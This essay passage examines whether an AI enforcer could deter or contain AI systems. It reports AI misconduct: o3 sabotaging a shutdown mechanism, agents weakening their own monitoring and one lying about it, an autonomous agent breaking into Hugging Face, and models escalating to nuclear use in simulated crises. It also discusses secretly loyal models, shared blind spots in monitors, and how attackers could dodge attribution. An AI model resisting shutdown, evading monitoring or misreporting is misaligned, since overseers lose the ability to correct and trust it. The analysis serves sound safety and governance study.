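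The chief executive of a company staffed mostly by AI systems could also tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to robots that an army would test and buy. The army would have trouble detecting the loyalty if the company's technology was far ahead of its own.

A few people with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to design weapons, hack into military robots or plan a political takeover, even if they didn't control an army. The three estimate that by 2030 a leading company might be able to run millions or even billions of AI workers. They add that past coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions, when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in.

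Making AI systems obey reliably wouldn't solve this problem, since a perfectly obedient system would also obey someone staging a coup. AI could also weaken the stationary bandit's motive for protecting people. Olson's ruler protects them because their work pays for his government. If machines produced most of the income, he would lose little revenue when people died, and protecting them would depend much more on his goodwill or the other restraints.

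### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

A Forethought paper recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. It also recommends that they let outside experts check models, training data and training code for secret loyalties, and that they protect their systems against their own senior executives. Finally, it recommends that developers share their best models with several independent organisations so that no small group has exclusive access.

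They argue that governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought's later proposals include requiring several people to approve certain uses of autonomous weapons and limiting where the weapons can operate. Government agencies would keep records of everything their AI systems did, and software would report suspicious behaviour to a court or a legislative committee. Officials who saw abuses in secret programmes would be free to tell the legislature.

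If these safeguards worked, AI could strengthen the restraint instead of removing it. A human soldier may obey an illegal order because he fears prison or because everyone around him is obeying. A machine trained to follow the law would have neither motive, so an army of such machines might have refused to take part in the Rwandan genocide. The machines would also leave records that auditors could check much more easily than a soldier's private intentions.

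That argument is weaker when a ruler controls the law. In El Salvador, judges installed by the ruling party declared Bukele's re-election legal, so a law-following machine would have had little reason to object. Its designers could instead train it to protect the constitutional order, but it would then have to judge for itself when a government had violated that order. If it judged wrongly, people might find it hard to correct a well-armed system that had stopped obeying orders.

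Davidson and his co-authors accept that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they reply that some safeguards would be beyond any one person's control, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never consider a coup. They also think powerful people have a reason to support the safeguards now, while none of them can be sure who would end up in charge. This last argument weakens as one company or country pulls ahead, because its leaders can be more confident that they would end up in charge.

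The three also recommend against building one centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Supporters of a central enforcer could claim that exception, since they want the enforcer to prevent war among AI systems. They would still have to divide command of it among several people, which might slow its response to an attack.

The delay may not be a serious problem. Suppose five people hold keys to the enforcer and any three can order it to act. If each has a 10 per cent chance of joining a coup, independently of the others, the chance that at least three will join is about 0.9 per cent. If each also has a 90 per cent chance, again independently, of answering in time during a real attack, at least three will answer about 99 per cent of the time. With these numbers, shared command is safer and more reliable than a single commander. But if all five owe their jobs to the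 same president, or take advice from copies of the same compromised AI, they may all join the coup together, and the risk could return to 10 per cent.

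## How far AI systems resemble the people and states in the record

The police and governments in the historical record dealt with people who had one body each, were roughly equal in strength and died within a few decades. AI systems may share none of these traits. Some of these differences could make a central enforcer more effective than any human state, while others could make it useless or much more dangerous.

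### Equality of strength

Hobbes thought people needed a common power because even the weakest could kill the strongest. This equality in strength also makes such a power possible, since nobody is strong enough to hold out alone against an organised police force.

AI systems have no natural limit of this kind. A person can't double their strength overnight, but a company that doubles its chips can run about twice as many copies of its best model. One system could outgrow its rivals and its enforcer, and then Hendrycks's coalition would fail too.

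*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for people and wants their zinc, which it can buy or steal. People can take the zinc back and punish the AI, but they lose something by doing so. Suppose they would lose 10 from a theft and 4 from punishing it (invented figures). The threat of punishment is then believable, and the AI does better to trade. If they would lose 15 from punishing it, they would put up with the theft, and the AI can predict that. A completely selfish system might therefore obey the law, but only while it is too weak to evade punishment and people find punishing it worthwhile. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that deterrence would work against an uncontrolled system that could copy itself and secure its own computing power.

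Inequality could also reduce fighting, since a system that plainly can't win has less reason to attack. But the weaker systems would then have to accept whatever terms the strongest one set.

### Something to lose

Prison takes years from the only life a prisoner has, but the owner of a deleted AI agent may lose almost nothing if a backup can replace the agent a minute later. An owner with 1,000 running copies loses 0.1 per cent of them when an enforcer deletes one. To meet the deterrence condition, the enforcer would have to take something that all the copies need or that the owner values, such as chips, money or network access.

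*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists several sanctions for AI agents. Developers could lower an agent's reward in training, cut off its access to tools, shared memory or other agents, or exclude it from a network for a fixed period. Lowering the reward works by changing the system, so it isn't a threat in the usual sense. *Deviant Machines* (2026) warns that penalties in training may teach a system to evade its overseers, unless developers keep the signals they penalise separate from the signals they monitor.

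*Deviant Machines* also found no case, among the AI incidents it examined, of a system holding back because it expected punishment. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because a collection of incidents leaves out the attacks that deterrence prevented. But it means nobody can yet point to an example of deterrence working on an AI system outside an experiment.

Most deployed systems may have no lasting interests for an enforcer to threaten, according to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026). Developers could try to create such interests, but a system that wanted to survive might resist shutdown or hide its defects. In tests by Palisade Research, cited by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib in *How to Count AIs* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when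 told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. They may have been trying to finish their tasks rather than to survive, but either goal could give a system threatened with deletion a reason to attack the enforcer.

Arbel and his co-authors want to give AI systems property to lose. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", a company that AI systems run but a registered human owns. It would hold its own money and computing power, and courts could fine it. An AI system needs computing power to pursue almost any goal, so a fine should influence it even if it isn't conscious or doesn't care about the law. But the same need gives AI systems a reason to acquire as much computing power as they can, and letting them own chips to make them easier to punish also lets them grow stronger.

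Punishing an AI system's owner would often be simpler than punishing the system. Arbel and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because owners may be abroad, bankrupt or unable to foresee what their agents will do. They compare punishing only owners to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's murders but never the employee. The comparison is imperfect because Walmart can't retrain its employees' characters or switch them off, whereas the owner of an AI system can often do something close to both.

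*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a sanction that AI agents could apply to one another. Once someone had verified a breach, each agent that dealt with the offender would restrict what the offender could do, then restore its standing after it made amends. The proposal is based on a hunting band in which even low-status members could snub an accomplished hunter named Cephu. Nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes an AI agent's later behaviour.

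A sanction can still contain an agent that it doesn't deter. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, limits agents' activity to contain rather than deter those that keep no memory between sessions. Police also rely on containment when they arrest repeat robbers. A company that hosts a model could block every copy at once, which police can't do to a gang, so containment may carry over to AI better than deterrence does.

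### Detection and attribution

Denmark's DNA database cut reoffending sharply even though it only slightly raised the chance of identifying an offender. Software can record every step an AI agent takes, so an enforcer of AI systems could in principle raise that chance far more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends verifiable identifiers that show which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that each running copy of an agent needs its own identifier, because two identical agents can behave differently.

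A 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how hard it can be to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous agent that had broken into its systems, but nothing in the attack revealed who was behind it. OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own tests. The source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

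*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for tracing an AI agent to the customer account behind it. An investigator plants a distinctive phrase, such as an unusual reference code, where the agent will read it, and the company that hosts the underlying model searches its logs for that phrase to find the account. This was almost perfectly reliable when the owner wasn't trying to hide. Because a careful attacker could rewrite incoming text to remove odd phrases, the researchers also used combinations of features that the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call.

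The method works only if the hosting company is honest, and it can't trace a model that runs entirely on its owner's computers. This includes any model a government runs in its own data centres, so attribution is weakest in the conflicts that could do the most damage.

An enforcer also has to know which copies share the same goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for Betty's crimes, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna gives Betty no reason to stop. If the twins want the same things and don't mind which twin gets them, Anna can take the blame while Betty carries on, so a court would have to punish both. An enforcer could use logs to find out which copy acted, but not whether other copies would willingly sacrifice it.

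AI systems may also interfere with the monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said in an October report that two agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring of them, and that one had falsely denied it.

### Independence

Police officers differ in upbringing, loyalty and judgement, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next. An AI enforcer might run on the same model as the systems it polices. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) cites research showing that language models make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent. If three models check a payment by reading the same email, a convincing forgery of that email may fool all three.

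If three monitors each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their errors are independent, 0.1 per cent of attacks get past all three. If half of each monitor's misses instead come from a blind spot that all three share, about 5 per cent get through, fifty times as many.

*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes the same danger in an investment system with 21 portfolio-building agents, and recommends combining models from different developers with ordinary programs that follow fixed rules. Mixing models helps less when developers train them on similar data. The programs won't share a language model's blind spots, but agents can learn to game fixed thresholds, as the paper on the market experiment warned.

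### Speed

Human enforcement can work even when it is slow, because a thief who gets away today may still go to prison next month. An AI system could cripple a rival before anyone read the first alert, and the attack might leave the attacker too strong to punish later. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* therefore calls for automated containment that works as fast as the AI systems do.

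People are already struggling to keep up with security work. Reports of software vulnerabilities rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to Chocron and colleagues. The American standards agency that catalogues them processed a record number in 2025, but its backlog still grew.

An automated enforcer could keep up, but it would make many mistakes just as fast. If one interaction in a million is an attack, and the enforcer wrongly flags one harmless interaction in 10,000, it would freeze about 100 innocent agents for every attacker. An error rate that low would barely weaken deterrence, but if some of the frozen agents run hospitals or power grids, the freezes could do more harm than the attacks. Human reviewers could catch many of the errors and might refuse to carry out an abusive order, but waiting for them would make enforcement much slower.

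### Duration

Human rulers die, so their promises may not outlast them. But their deaths have also ended some of the worst tyrannies. The Soviet labour camps, for example, began to empty after Stalin died in 1953.

An AI enforcer might never die. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. The institution could store an exact digital record of its goals in many places, so that no local disaster would destroy every copy. AI systems that shared the goals could do all its work. It could check whether later systems had drifted from the goals by restoring earlier ones to judge their decisions. The institution would also need enough force to defeat any outside threat, which it might have if most of the world's economic and military powers had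 agreed to create it.

A declining rival may attack a rising one because it can't trust the rising one to keep a promise. A permanent enforcer could solve this problem by guaranteeing the promise. Unlike UN peacekeepers, who may leave when their funding runs out, it would stay. But any mistake in its goals would also last, and over time the harm can outweigh the benefit. Suppose an enforcer has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of turning tyrannical. If each tyranny lasts 30 years on average before a better government replaces it, people live under tyranny about 3 per cent of the time. If a tyranny never ends, there is a 63 per cent chance that people will be living under one after 1,000 years.

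Some proposals, such as Goertzel's Nanny, set a date for the enforcer to give up power. Such a deadline works only if somebody is still strong enough by then to enforce it.

### Who the parties would be

AI systems can fight because their owners disagree or because the systems themselves have gone wrong. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, lists five possible causes of conflict between intelligent agents. Four of them could lead to disaster even if every system served its owner faithfully: misjudged strength or resolve, promises that nobody can trust, clashing commitments, and punishment for an attack that never happened. The fifth is that a system doesn't want an agreement or wants to harm others as an end in itself, and only this cause requires a fault in the system's own goals.

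If AI systems act for governments, the parties to a conflict are states, and enforcement has to bind governments, for instance through joint control of chips. The most relevant history is then the Holy Roman Empire, UN peacekeeping and the Baruch Plan. These cases give much less reason for confidence that an enforcer would reduce conflict than the fall in homicide within countries does.

Companies and individuals are already subject to a state that can fine or imprison them. If they direct the AI systems, that state can act as the enforcer once investigators can trace an attack to an owner, so a new AI authority may add little.

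When AI systems act against their owners' wishes, enforcement should take place at the developers and data centres that can cut them off. The attack on Hugging Face was closest to this case, because OpenAI had not ordered it and had good reason to help stop it.

These cases may be hard to tell apart in a crisis, because a government could order an attack and then blame a malfunction. A log might show which account was used but not whether the attack was intended. Holding owners responsible for everything their systems do would remove that excuse and encourage them to keep control of them. But punishing a nuclear power for an accident could start the kind of war the enforcer is meant to prevent.

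### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Governments that use AI in a crisis would need to know how it responds to threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced a move and secretly chose its actual move, which could differ from the one it announced. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the software replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

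Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's nuclear moves to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

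GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them, but the result is a reason to test models under time pressure before trusting them in a crisis. Sharing a model didn't prevent escalation when Claude played a copy of itself, as the game turned nuclear by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh.

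A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found that models chose to use nuclear weapons much less often. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose to use the weapons more than 1.9 per cent of the time. Payne's games let a crisis build over many turns, while these questions asked for a single decision, which may explain much of the difference.

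The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. A rival or an enforcer would have little basis for predicting how such a system would respond to a threat.

All these models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, and no lives were at stake. The threats in Payne's games came from a rival nuclear power rather than an authority that could overpower both sides. In the market experiment, where models faced fines they could not resist, collusion fell steeply. Payne's results therefore apply more to Hobbes's kings than to their subjects, and suggest that AI systems advising armed states may be harder to deter than AI systems under a much stronger authority.

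### How well each condition carries over

In the table, "strongly" means that a condition that helped human enforcers would probably also hold for AI systems. The grades are rough judgements, and two conditions need separate grades for different cases.

| Condition | Among people | Carries over to AI | Effect on a central enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough equality of strength | Nobody could resist the state alone | Weakly | Fails if one system outgrows the rest |
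| Something to lose: the AI system | One body and one life | Not at all, if the owner has a backup | Has to contain agents or take their resources |
| Something to lose: the owner | Money and freedom | Strongly, except for powerful states | Can deter owners who control their systems |
| Detection: models on a company's servers | Witnesses and physical evidence | Strongly, if the company keeps and shares logs | Could identify more offenders than police do |
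| Detection: models on the owner's computers | Witnesses and physical evidence | Weakly | May punish the wrong party or nobody |
| Independence | Officers differ in judgement and loyalty | Weakly | One flaw could disable every monitor |
| Speed | Punishment could come later | Weakly | Has to act automatically, with more harm from errors |
| Duration | Rulers die and governments fall | Not at all | More reliable promises, but possibly permanent mistakes |
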